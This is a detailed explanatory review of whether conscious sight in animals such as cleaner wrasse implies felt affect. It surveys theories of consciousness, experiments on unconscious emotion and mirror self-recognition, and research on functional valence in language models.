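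If Irvine is right, the division makes it harder to infer pain from the mirror test, because evaluation belongs with the hallmarks tested by associative learning, whereas a mirror mainly tests how an animal represents its body. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) responded to Irvine and other critics with a minimal functional architecture meant to link the capacities. They also defended their emphasis on learning over the modelling of space.

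A related objection is that the list of capacities might be what Halina, Harrison and Klein, in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness*, call a clutter instead of a cluster. They argue that the framework provides no way to distinguish the two without a theory of the mechanism that produces consciousness. A long enough list may be sufficient for consciousness because it happens to include the one capacity that matters. Suppose global accessibility alone produces experience, and evaluation is on the list only because animals need it for this kind of learning. Every animal that passed the learning tests would still be conscious and able to evaluate things, but an animal whose consciousness we had established in some other way might not evaluate anything.

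This possibility is most serious for simple animals. Creatures that lack several of the hallmarks might have a limited form of sentience, in which case the learning would mark a later and more stable stage of consciousness. Birch and colleagues can accept this, because they never claimed that animals without the learning are unconscious. But then their framework cannot rule out an early or unusual animal with conscious senses and no felt affect.

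Gottlieb objects that the marker is less neutral between theories than it appears. Trace conditioning plausibly requires working memory, so it is evidence of consciousness under workspace theory, but Lamme's theory and most higher-order theories do not link such learning to consciousness in the way required. Gottlieb's standard for evidence is demanding. Consciousness must be probable enough, and there must probably be an explanatory link between it and the learning. He grants that the marker might count as evidence under many more theories if evidence only had to raise the probability of consciousness.

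Higher-order theorists reject the framework at an earlier point, because they think an animal could have all eight hallmarks without representing its own mental states, which they believe consciousness requires. Birch and colleagues reply that there is no convincing evidence for this requirement. They may be right, but the inference from learning to felt affect then depends on rejecting one of the main families of theories.

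### If affect comes first

Affect-first theories hold that conscious sight depends on feeling. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp defended a view of this kind in 1998, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms has developed it since. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), Solms, Grimbly and colleagues hold that affect evolved before other forms of consciousness and that animals still need it to perceive or think consciously.

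They begin with homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its temperature, oxygen and other conditions within safe limits. Reflexes usually maintain these conditions, but they can fail in unfamiliar circumstances. If an animal is trapped in a burning building, for example, breathing normally no longer keeps enough oxygen in its blood. If the animal feels air hunger, it can try something else and notice whether the feeling gets better or worse. An animal cannot attend to every need at once, so it feels only those that currently have priority. A person giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the end.

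Solms and colleagues think conscious perception serves these needs by giving feelings a context, as in "I feel like this about that". They cite experiments in which researchers kept an image perfectly still relative to a person's eye and it faded from view. They take the disappearance of a perfectly predictable image to suggest that conscious perception and affect both depend on felt uncertainty. They also regard affect as what we ordinarily call the waking state, and think no other experience is possible without it.

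If this is right, any animal that consciously sees must also feel something, but the feeling need not be pain. The same caveat applies to Veit's claim that evaluation came first.

The weakest step in Solms's argument is from waking to affect. Damage to arousal systems in the brainstem can abolish all experience, so conscious sight depends on them. But sight and affect could both depend on arousal without sight depending on affect. To show that sight depends on affect, Solms would have to show that arousal always feels good or bad. The fading image is also poor evidence, because it has a simpler explanation. Cells in the visual system respond mainly to change, so they stop signalling when the image does not move, whatever the person feels.

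Solms and colleagues acknowledge that some affective functions may be unconscious. They also say it is "by no means obvious" how animals got from sensations with built-in affect, such as disgust, to neutral ones, such as the colour blue, if any sensations are truly neutral. If some are, the theory has to explain why they still require affect in the background. LeDoux and Brown disagree with the theory more fundamentally. They think the older parts of the brain, which Panksepp believed produce feelings, produce only unconscious reactions.

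The 2026 paper applies the theory to a computer program that must satisfy three needs to survive in a simulated world. The program receives only limited signals about its simulated body and surroundings, and must infer their causes. It prioritizes the need it infers is most important, and its confidence in its plans rises and falls as it acts. Solms and colleagues think these changes in confidence could amount to feelings.

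They predict that the agent would keep returning to a place where it detected signals that used to accompany relief, even after those signals stopped doing so, much as zebrafish return to a place where they have received a drug. They admit that this behaviour would prove little by itself, since a program with a faulty sensor and no feelings could do the same. They base their case on the mechanism that would produce the behaviour. They argue that we have no better way to judge whether another system feels, but this will persuade only people who already accept that such a mechanism is enough for feeling.

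Even if the agent did feel something, this would not show that sight depends on affect. A creature that consciously saw but felt nothing good or bad would count against the theory. Solms and colleagues are trying to build something closer to the opposite, a simple system that feels but has only a limited model of the world around it.

### The same evidence under different theories

The Digital Consciousness Model shows how much the choice of theory matters. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*) built it mainly to assess AI systems, but also applied it to humans and chickens. It combines 13 "stances", which include formal theories and looser views, such as the view that consciousness requires a living body or something like one. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, which provide evidence about 20 broader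 features. How strongly each feature counts as evidence of consciousness depends on the stance.

One indicator is self-recognition, for example in a mirror. Another is having internal representations of oneself that differ from one's representations of others, which counts towards a feature called self-modelling. In the model, self-modelling is overwhelming evidence of consciousness under the higher-order stance and strong evidence under attention schema theory, which explains consciousness by the brain's model of its own attention. The other eleven stances do not include self-modelling.

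Shiller and colleagues give approximate likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a feature is in a conscious system than in an unconscious one. The ratio for self-modelling is about 45 under the higher-order stance and 6.7 under attention schema theory. Suppose we start with their illustrative probability of one in six (0.17) that an animal is conscious, then learn only that it has self-modelling. The probability rises to 0.9 under the higher-order stance and 0.57 under attention schema theory, but stays at 0.17 under the other eleven stances.

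Evaluative cognition, the capacity to judge things as good or bad, is the feature closest to affect. It appears under only one stance, simple valence, where it too would raise the probability from 0.17 to 0.57. No stance lists both self-modelling and evaluative cognition. So, at the level of features, evidence that an animal represents itself cannot raise the model's probability that it evaluates things. This result comes from the model's design rather than from data about animals. Shiller and colleagues assumed that features are independent once we know whether a system is conscious, an assumption they call implausible.

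Using all the indicators together, the estimated probability that chickens are conscious is 0.2 under the higher-order stance and 0.82 under one that emphasises control of a body. These figures are rough because only two experts completed the survey about chickens and the starting probability was arbitrary. When Shiller and colleagues used fewer grades of evidential strength, the estimate under workspace theory fell from about 0.57 to about 0.3.

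Experts disagree too much about the stances to settle which one to use. Thirteen consciousness experts rated each stance's plausibility from 0 to 10, and their scores ranged from 2 to 9 for the higher-order stance and from 0 to 9 for simple valence. The model also keeps each stance's weight fixed when it combines the results, even though evidence about an animal can count for or against the theories. For example, if we were sure that a fish consciously saw but could not represent its own mental states, we should have less confidence in higher-order theories.

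The table below sets out how strongly conscious sight would support felt affect under each view.

| Theory | Predicted link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local theories (Lamme, Zeki) | Weak | Each system can produce its own experience |
| Higher-order theories, including LeDoux and Brown on emotion | Variable | Both require the animal to represent its own states, but fear also requires it to represent itself as in danger |
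| Global workspace theory | Moderate to strong | One workspace can carry both, if affective signals exist and can enter it |
| Searle's unified field | Moderate to strong | Sight shows that there is a field, which affect could also modify |
| Unlimited associative learning | Strong for evaluation, less certain for feeling | An animal that can learn in this way about what it sees must be able to assign value |
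| Affect-first theories (Panksepp, Solms) | Certain for some feeling, but not for pain | Conscious sight depends on affect |

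## Valenced states and conscious states as two separate conditions

Felt affect requires a state that is both valenced and conscious. Most theories of consciousness address only the second condition.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, uses sharks to illustrate this. To experience colour, a shark would need a visual system that represents colour, and those representations would have to be conscious. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart. We can therefore conclude that they don't experience colour, without deciding whether they experience anything at all. But if biologists found the right cells in some species of shark, this would show only that the species would experience colour if its vision were conscious.

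The same applies to affect, which gives four combinations.

| Is the creature conscious? | Does it have valenced states? | Does it have felt affect? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Only if some of its valenced states are conscious | A human being |
| Yes | No | No | An imaginary creature that sees colours but values nothing |
| No | Yes | No | An animal that learns from rewards and injuries but experiences nothing |
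| No | No | No | A stone |

A wrasse that sees consciously might still have no valenced states, and one that weighs food against danger probably has valenced states but might not be conscious. Even a wrasse that did both might never feel anything good or bad, because all its valenced states might be unconscious.

### Conscious without felt affect

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans do have emotions but have learned to control them.

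He knows of no human like this. The nearest case to a person without negative experiences is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of pleasant experiences. Some people with major depression have anhedonia, a greatly reduced ability to feel pleasure, though some researchers think the condition has more to do with motivation. A Vulcan would lack both negative and positive experiences, and these partial cases don't show that one person could lack both.

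Some philosophers doubt that Vulcans are possible because they think, as Searle did, that every conscious state feels good or bad to some degree. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that a scale running from negative to positive should have a neutral point. This is a good reason to think that a single experience can be neutral, but a weaker reason to think that a creature could have only neutral experiences, since our own neutral moments occur in minds that can also feel pleasure and pain.

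Another doubt is whether a Vulcan would be motivated to act. Kant wrote that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know about objects without being moved by them. Chalmers answers that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other. His Vulcans might pursue science because they judge it important.

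The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a simpler creature, a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional ones of brightness. Kant's doubt doesn't arise for the blob, because it has nothing to do and so needs no motivation. If such a creature is possible, consciousness does not require felt affect, whether or not Vulcans are possible.

A wrasse could not live like the blob, because it has to find food and avoid predators. It presumably isn't motivated by a judgment that food is important, so something else in its brain must make it do both. If a wrasse sees consciously but feels nothing good or bad, then it most likely has valenced states that it doesn't feel. Chalmers's definition covers this case too, since his Vulcans lack only conscious affect.

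The possibility of Vulcans, like the human dissociations, doesn't show how often consciousness and felt affect occur together. Chalmers expects all or most conscious animals to have affect, because it seems to him to be among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolution. He finds it very plausible that insects feel pain if they are conscious. He is much less confident about AI systems, because engineers know how to build something like perception and thought but have no standard proposal for building affect. Someone who shares these opinions can think Vulcans are possible and still treat conscious sight in a fish as strong evidence of felt affect. However, Chalmers doesn't argue for the evolutionary claim in any detail, and the comparisons between slugs, crabs and insects don't settle it.

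Chalmers also uses Vulcans to argue that felt affect matters less, morally, than most people suppose. He thinks killing a Vulcan would be roughly as bad as killing a human. He defends this by imagining people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If their lives matter as much as anyone's, it would be odd if losing those faint feelings made an enormous difference. Luke Roelofs responded with a compromise in which a being matters if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether or not they feel good or bad. This would include Vulcans but exclude the blob, about which Chalmers himself is unsure.

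### Drinking more without feeling better

The psychologists Berridge and Winkielman (2003) argued in *What is an unconscious emotion* that people can like something unconsciously. They thought that a person could fail to feel a positive or negative reaction, and not just be unaware of its cause, even when the reaction was strong enough to change what the person did next.

The experiments on thirsty people mentioned earlier tested this idea. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then showed them eight neutral faces to classify as male or female. Before each neutral face, a hidden face appeared for 16 milliseconds. The hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry for a given student. The students then rated their mood and helped themselves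 to a fruit-flavoured drink from a jug, with the order varying between students. They didn't know that the experimenters were weighing what they poured and drank.

The effect depended on thirst. The table gives the estimates for students who were well above average in thirst.

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured (ml) | 37 | 58 | 79 |
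| Amount drunk (ml) | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| Mood (from −5 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, yet they reported no better mood. Their mood was slightly worse, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. When the experimenters later asked which of two faces had just flashed up, the students were right 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

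In a second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink and rated it. Among those who rated it straight away, the thirstier ones would have paid 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted to drink more after happy faces. This time the mood questionnaire had 20 adjectives, such as "excited", "irritable" and "afraid", and the faces still did not significantly change the thirsty students' answers.

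Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a change in mood is never conclusive. With so few students, they could have missed a small change. The effect on behaviour was also fragile. It disappeared in a later round, when the hidden faces had the opposite expression, and in the second study the effect on price disappeared if students filled in the mood questionnaire first.

It is also unclear whether the students had an unfelt liking or an unfelt desire. The hidden faces changed how much they wanted to drink and what they would pay for the drink, but not how delicious they said it was. Winkielman and colleagues interpret this as a change in the drink's incentive value, or power to attract. If wanting and liking are separate, as Berridge has long argued, the results are better evidence of unconscious wanting than of unconscious liking. A fish might want food in the same way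 without having any state that would feel pleasant if that state were conscious.

### The dispute over unseen pictures

The drinking studies assume that the students didn't see the hidden faces. As Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues pointed out in *Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (2015), many such experiments show every picture for the same fixed time and don't check what people see on each trial. People's attention varies from moment to moment, so they may see some of the pictures, and those few could produce the whole effect. The drinking studies have this weakness because the experimenters used only a separate task to test whether students could recognise the faces.

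Lähteenmäki and colleagues ran five experiments with 178 people, who rated how clearly they had seen each hidden picture on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (clearly). When people reported seeing nothing, they could only guess whether the picture was pleasant or unpleasant, and the picture had no measurable effect on how they responded to the next one. When they were at least partly aware of the picture, they could judge its pleasantness, but this took them longer than telling what it showed, such as an animal. The researchers concluded that people have to recognise a picture consciously before they can evaluate it.

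Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, disputed this. They focused on the two experiments that used priming, in which people usually classify a visible picture faster when a hidden picture from the same category comes just before it. Lähteenmäki and colleagues had shown the hidden pictures for either 10 or 80 milliseconds. Wentura and colleagues thought that 10 milliseconds was probably too short for any effect and that 80 was long enough for people to see most of the pictures; the average in earlier studies was 42. They reanalysed the data and found no priming at 10 milliseconds, even on the few trials where people said they had seen something. At 80 milliseconds, pictures that people had seen produced clear priming, but too few went unseen to tell whether unseen pictures had a small effect.

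Wentura and colleagues then got mixed results in their own experiments, in which people classified visible faces as angry or sad after being shown a hidden angry or sad face.

| People | Hidden face shown for | Did they rate visibility? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 20, 40 or 60 ms | Yes | At 40 ms, faces that people reported not seeing, or only glimpsing, sped up matching responses by about 16 ms |
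| 115 | 20, 40 or 60 ms | No | No overall priming at 40 ms, but clear priming at 60 ms |
| 86 | 40 ms | No | Priming |
| 122 | 40 ms | Yes | No priming, even from faces people had partly seen |

In the last group, people took about 1,000 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 650 in the group that did the same task without ratings. Wentura and colleagues concluded that rating every picture can disrupt the effect researchers are using the ratings to study. This is a serious problem for Lähteenmäki and colleagues, because their case depends on such ratings. Wentura and colleagues also concluded that affective processing does not require awareness, but their evidence for this is weaker, because priming at 40 milliseconds appeared in only some groups. They also counted people as unaware if they had glimpsed something but couldn't tell what it was, which someone with a stricter standard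 would reject.

Neither side measured whether people felt anything. In the priming experiments, a faster response shows that the brain had processed the expression on a hidden face, but the person may have had no emotional reaction to it, conscious or unconscious. So Wentura and colleagues could be entirely right without establishing unfelt affect, and Lähteenmäki and colleagues could be entirely right without ruling it out. Even if some of the thirsty students had glimpsed an angry face, it would still be surprising that they drank so much less without feeling any worse. The evidence for unfelt affect therefore comes mainly from studies that measure both behaviour and feeling, including those of the partly blind patients whose faces begin to copy expressions they cannot see.

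### Three probabilities multiplied together

The probability that an animal has felt affect is the product of three others:

P(felt affect) = P(conscious) × P(valenced state given conscious) × P(that state is felt given both)

In the invented group of 100 species, 50 are conscious and 35 have felt affect. Suppose that 45 of the 50 conscious species have valenced states, and that 35 of those 45 feel at least some of them. A species picked at random then has a 0.5 probability of being conscious, a 0.9 probability of having valenced states if it is conscious, and a probability of about 0.78 of feeling some of those states if it is conscious and has them. The product is 0.35. The second probability has to be the proportion among conscious species. If 30 of the 50 unconscious species also have valenced states, then 75 of the 100 species have them, and using 0.75 instead of 0.9 would give 0.29,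 which is too low.

| What we learn about the species | Probability of felt affect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 |
| It is conscious | 0.70 |
| It has valenced states | 0.47 |
| It is conscious and has valenced states | 0.78 |
| It has no valenced states | 0 |

Evidence of consciousness and evidence of valence each make felt affect more likely here. But once we are sure of both, more evidence of the same kinds cannot raise the probability of felt affect above 0.78. If we assumed that conscious animals feel their valenced states, we would conclude that all 45 species have felt affect and be wrong about ten of them.

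The drinking studies are a reason not to make that assumption, though they don't show that any such species exist. The students may have had one reaction they did not feel, but they certainly felt others. If we ask whether human beings ever feel their valenced states, the third probability is practically 1. We don't know whether the same is true of fish. A fish's brain might use signals of value to control its behaviour without ever passing them to the system that makes its sight conscious.

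Behaviour may not reveal whether an animal feels a valenced state. Researchers often judge whether an animal likes something by how much of it the animal eats or drinks, but the amount the thirsty students drank changed when their reported mood did not. A wrasse that ate more of one food than another could likewise have a valenced state without feeling it, even if we knew that the wrasse was conscious.

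Some people object that unfelt valence is a contradiction. McClelland quotes Mark Solms, who asks how anyone could have a feeling without feeling it. If valence is conscious by definition, the third probability is 1. But in the example, only 35 of the 50 conscious species would then have valenced states, so the second probability would drop from 0.9 to 0.7 and the product would still be 0.35. The definition moves the uncertainty into the second probability without reducing it. McClelland suggests that people who dislike the idea of unconscious valence can instead speak of states that would have valence if they were conscious.

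### Valence in language models

McClelland proposes that developers avoid building AI systems with valenced states, because a system without them cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland thinks we have little prospect of finding out whether an AI system is conscious, since nobody can explain why any physical process comes with experience. But whether a system has valenced states is an ordinary scientific question, difficult but open to progress. The proposal would therefore prevent artificial suffering without anyone having to settle whether machines can be conscious.

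McClelland claims that a system with valenced states would be sentient if those states were conscious, but not that valenced states alone would make it sentient. McClelland does not estimate how likely current systems are to have valence or propose a test for it. The proposal also assumes that only sentient beings matter morally, which Chalmers denies.

The shortcut is less useful for fish because it works by showing that valence is absent. Goldfish learn from good and bad results, so they probably have valenced states in the sense McClelland needs. The unanswered questions are whether goldfish are conscious and whether they feel those states.

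Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines whether large language models have functional valence. By this he means states that play the same role in thought and behaviour as our pleasant and unpleasant states, but that may or may not be conscious. He reviews three studies from 2026.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recorded the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about characters with 171 different emotions. The main dimension of variation in these patterns correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are. Ren and colleagues gave 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. The answers were consistent enough to place the conversations on a single scale, and models were more likely to end conversations that scored low, though this link was much stronger in some models than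 others. Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with rewarded and penalised squares. They found a pattern of activity that tracked success and failure, even in unrelated mathematics problems. When they pushed the activity towards failure, the model expressed doubt about its answers and kept interrupting its reasoning.

Williams accepts that all three groups found internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength, and respond predictably to events. But a preference or a belief about how somebody else feels could also meet these conditions, so he looks for more distinctive features of valence.

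One feature of valenced states is that people try to change unpleasant ones directly, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache without treating its cause. None of the three groups tested whether a model would do anything similar, or looked for the effects that moods have on attention, memory and judgement in humans and other animals. Another feature is that a person's pain belongs to that person. Claude uses the same patterns to represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters, which counts somewhat against valence. Williams notes that people probably also use some of the same brain machinery for their own and others' emotions, so this evidence isn't decisive.

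More recent work by Gilg and colleagues comes closer to showing that a model compares different options on one internal scale. Altering activity along that scale could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected, though they did not find this effect in a larger model. Williams concludes that researchers have neither established nor ruled out functional valence in language models. He leaves aside whether the models are conscious, and says that functional valence would not be enough for sentience.

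In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied a small model, Gemma-2-9B-it, playing a simple game. It had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but the instructions attached a described pain to choosing 3 or a described pleasure to choosing 2. The model's internal activity distinguished the pain instructions from the pleasure instructions perfectly, starting in its earliest layers, but a simple count of the words in the instructions could also make much of this distinction. When Bianco and Shiller altered the activity in later layers along the direction that separated pain from pleasure, the model's preference between 2 and 3 shifted. This result is more informative than the separation alone.

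This shows that the model uses information about described pain and pleasure when it chooses, but not that it has a state that is bad for it. A person playing a video game can steer a character away from pain without being in pain. Bianco and Shiller take no position on whether the model is conscious or has moral status.

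## What an animal needs in order to pass the mirror test

Mason and Lavery's third premise is that passing the mirror test is evidence only of visual and bodily awareness. This could be wrong if passing also requires something else, such as some knowledge of one's own mind, or if an animal could pass without experiencing anything.

### Gallup's chimpanzees

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first mark test in 1970 and described it in more detail in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He kept young wild-born chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage with a full-length mirror, in an otherwise empty room. For the first day or two they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would to another chimpanzee. Then they began using the mirror to groom places they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

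Gallup thought the chimpanzees had recognised themselves but worried that his impressions would not convince others. After ten days he took the mirror away, anaesthetised each chimpanzee, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had already tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he could not feel or smell it. Once the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. They touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror, and sometimes looked at or sniffed their fingers afterwards.

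As a control, Gallup marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee and ignored the dye. Three species of macaque failed the test after up to three weeks with a mirror. Gallup later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours of exposure over five months, and it still showed no convincing sign of recognising itself.

Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror* quotes Gallup's recollection that the result "didn't require any statistics". The psychologist Celia Heyes disagreed. In *Self-recognition in primates*, Heyes (1995) complained that the early reports gave only group totals, so readers could not tell how much individual animals differed. In a later study, 30 chimpanzees averaged 2.5 touches in half an hour without the mirror and 3.9 with it, and the numbers varied widely. In another study, only one chimpanzee in 11 touched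 its marks more often when the mirror was there.

Heyes also noticed that whenever animals had passed, the experimenters had observed them first without the mirror, a few hours after the anaesthetic, and then with it. Chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway, so they might have touched the marks more in the second period because they were more awake. She proposed comparing how often chimpanzees touched the marked ear and eyebrow with how often they touched the unmarked ones, with and without a mirror, and with nobody in the room. If they favoured the marked side only when they had a mirror, they must have used it to find the marks.

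The primatologist Frans de Waal thinks a 1997 study of chimpanzees answered the anaesthetic explanation. He adds in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019) that apes hardly need a mark test, since chimpanzees have often used his sunglasses as a mirror to inspect the insides of their mouths. But better data cannot remove Heyes's second objection, which is that an animal could use a mirror to inspect its body without having a concept of itself.

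### Which animals pass

In their 2022 paper on wrasse, Kohda and colleagues collected the pass rates reported for several species.

| Species | Number tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | About 40% |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 94% |
| Gorilla | 15 | About 30% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | About 30% |

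Most of these samples are tiny, and the figure for elephants comes from one animal. Researchers have also reported passes by horses and Indian house crows. Gibbons, monkeys, dogs, cats, pandas and parrots have generally failed. Gallup and James Anderson argued in 2020 that the evidence was conclusive only for chimpanzees and, to some degree, orangutans.

The wrasse total has since risen. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that 37 of 38 fish passed when they had a brown mark and a mirror covering a whole side of the tank. This total evidently leaves out fish that researchers marked before first showing them a mirror, because several of those did not pass.

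### The wrasse experiments

A wrasse put in front of a mirror first fights its reflection, mouth to mouth, for about three days. It then spends a few days making odd movements, such as dashing along the glass or shaking its body while facing the mirror. After that it mostly stays close to the mirror and seems to watch itself. In the standard test, researchers wait about a week, anaesthetise the fish lightly while it sleeps, and inject a spot of brown plastic just under the skin of its throat. The spot looks like the small crustaceans that wrasse pick off other fish.

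Eight of the 14 wrasse that passed in the 2022 study also faced the mirror with no mark on their throats and with a transparent mark. None scraped its throat in either condition, but with a brown mark they scraped their throats about 2.3 times an hour on average. They scraped the rest of their bodies about equally often in all three conditions, so the brown mark had not just made them restless.

The other six fish received a blue mark and a green mark, in varying order, and then a brown one, and they scraped only at the brown one. (The 2025 review by Kohda and colleagues counts five fish for each colour, ten in all, but the original report describes the same six fish receiving both.) This also answers Heyes's worry about anaesthetic for wrasse. Like the chimpanzees, the fish always spent time without the mirror first, but if they scraped more once the mirror was there only because they were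 more awake, they should have scraped at the blue and green marks too.

Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) replaced the mirror with photographs in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*. Wrasse attack strangers, so the researchers counted how often each of ten fish attacked various pictures, including composites of one fish's face on another's body.

| Photograph | Average attacks in five minutes, before any mirror | After passing the mark test |
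|---|---|---|
| Own face and body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face and body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face on stranger's body | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face on own body | Not tested | 19.0 |

The fish had evidently learned their own faces from the mirror. But they might have mistaken their own face for a familiar neighbour's, since wrasse also tolerate neighbours that keep to their own territory. To check, the researchers took the pictures away for a day and then returned them, which usually makes a territorial fish attack a neighbour again. On average, eight fish attacked their own face 1.5 times, a neighbour's 9.1 times and a stranger's 17.5 times. This is good evidence that they treated their own face differently from a neighbour's, but not that they recognised it as their own, because a reflection never attacks first and they might have taken it for an unusually harmless neighbour.

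A third experiment is harder to explain in that way. The researchers showed each of eight unmarked fish a photograph of itself with a brown mark added to the throat. Six scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. However, one fish produced 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six scraped only once.

Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, tested whether wrasse also learn how big they are. Larger wrasse usually win fights. Before seeing a mirror, fish were equally aggressive towards photographs of strangers, whether the stranger was 10% larger than them, the same size or 10% smaller. Eight of the fish then spent a week with a mirror and passed the mark test. Afterwards they were less aggressive towards the larger and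 same-sized strangers than towards the smaller ones. A partition kept them from seeing the photograph and the mirror at the same time. Seven fish that had no mirror stayed aggressive towards all three. The fish with a mirror also swam between the mirror and the photograph more often when the stranger was larger, as if to compare sizes.

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Seven attacked the reflection at first. All nine later approached it and turned or leaned while appearing to look at it, which the researchers interpret as the fish testing whether the reflection moved when they did. Six scraped their throats within two hours of the mirror appearing, one after about half an hour. On the third and fourth days, three fish picked up bits of shrimp,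 dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down the glass.

Sogawa and colleagues argue that the fish must already have had a sense of self, because they recognised themselves too quickly to have acquired one from the mirror. But two hours is long enough to learn something, and the fish spent part of that time on what looked like tests. The 2022 study had included nine fish with no experience of mirrors, five of which scraped within two hours. Their average delay before the first scrape was 82 minutes, the same figure that the university gave for the newer study. The two groups may therefore overlap, so counting them as independent results would be unsafe.

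### Objections to the fish results

Gallup and Anderson wanted positive results repeated, ideally by different laboratories, in a reasonable number of animals, and with further experiments to exclude other explanations. Kohda's group has met the demand for a reasonable number of animals better than anyone working on elephants or magpies. It has only partly met the demand for repetition, because new students ran the replication in 2022 but Kohda's laboratory in Osaka produced all of these studies.

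The group ran several experiments to answer particular objections. One objection was that the wrasse had learned only to ignore a fish in a particular place. This seemed to be true of two macaques that had grown used to their reflections, because they became aggressive again when researchers moved the mirror to another side of the cage. Six wrasse showed no aggression when the mirror moved. Another objection was that seeing any fish with a parasite makes a wrasse scrape itself. But when six marked fish saw another marked fish through clear glass for two hours, none of them scraped.

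Gallup and Anderson also expected animals with no experience of mirrors to fail. The five inexperienced fish that passed in 2022 are hard to reconcile with this expectation, although they scraped less often than experienced fish. Kohda and colleagues replied that there was little to compare these fish with, because Gallup had watched only two inexperienced chimpanzees, for 30 minutes each.

The most persistent objection is that the fish may feel the mark. De Waal points out that macaques fail the ordinary test but will use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in their heads, which they can presumably feel. On this view, the fish scrape only when they both feel something on their throat and see a spot there. In reply, Kohda's group injected the plastic about 3 mm deep in six fish, and these scraped equally often with and without a mirror. With the usual shallow mark, none of 14 fish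 scraped without a mirror. So the shallow mark doesn't seem to itch or hurt enough to cause scraping by itself, but the fish may still feel it faintly and scrape when they also see what looks like a parasite.

SciTechDaily's *Tiny Fish Stun Scientists With Mammal-Like Intelligence* (2026) quotes Shumpei Sogawa, who led the 2025 study, as saying that the fish were "likely aware of something unusual on their body" before the mirror appeared, and that this was why they scraped so soon. If so, this helps the critics, because those fish passed what de Waal calls a felt mark test, which he regards as easier. The marked photographs are better evidence because the fish shown them had no mark to feel.

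De Waal had another reason to doubt the first wrasse study, published in 2019. The fish performed one stereotyped action that many fish use anyway, whereas chimpanzees and dolphins do many different things in front of a mirror, some of which they never do elsewhere. The shrimp-dropping may begin to address this doubt, but only three fish did it. *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (2026), a report from the end of November in the Swiss magazine Tierwelt, still describes self-recognition in wrasse as disputed.

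### What recognising oneself might involve

Gallup's interpretation is the most demanding. He distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, and took self-recognition as a sign of that awareness. In later work he argued that an animal that passes has a sense of its own identity, of continuing through time and of being an agent, and can use knowledge of its own mind to understand others. Such an animal would need both experiences and the ability to reflect on them. If Gallup is right, the mirror test shows much more than Mason and Lavery suppose.

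The philosopher Alexandria Boyle replies in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that nothing in the task singles out the animal's mental properties. On Boyle's view, the animal has to use its mind to match what it sees with what it feels, but it doesn't have to think about its mind. Human evidence also counts against Gallup. Children recognise themselves in mirrors, usually at nearly two, long before they pass standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs. Some adults with brain damage can no longer recognise themselves in a mirror but still understand other people's minds. Each ability can occur without the other, so passing the mirror test doesn't guarantee an understanding of minds, although it might still be some evidence of one.

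Mason and Lavery adopt Robert Mitchell's account, which he calls kinaesthetic-visual matching. According to Mitchell, an animal can form a rough visual image of its body, perhaps little more than an outline, from the feeling of its own movements. In the mirror it sees a shape that fits this image and moves when the animal does. If it also understands that mirrors show things outside them, it can infer that the shape is its own body. The animal doesn't need to know anything about its own thoughts to do this.

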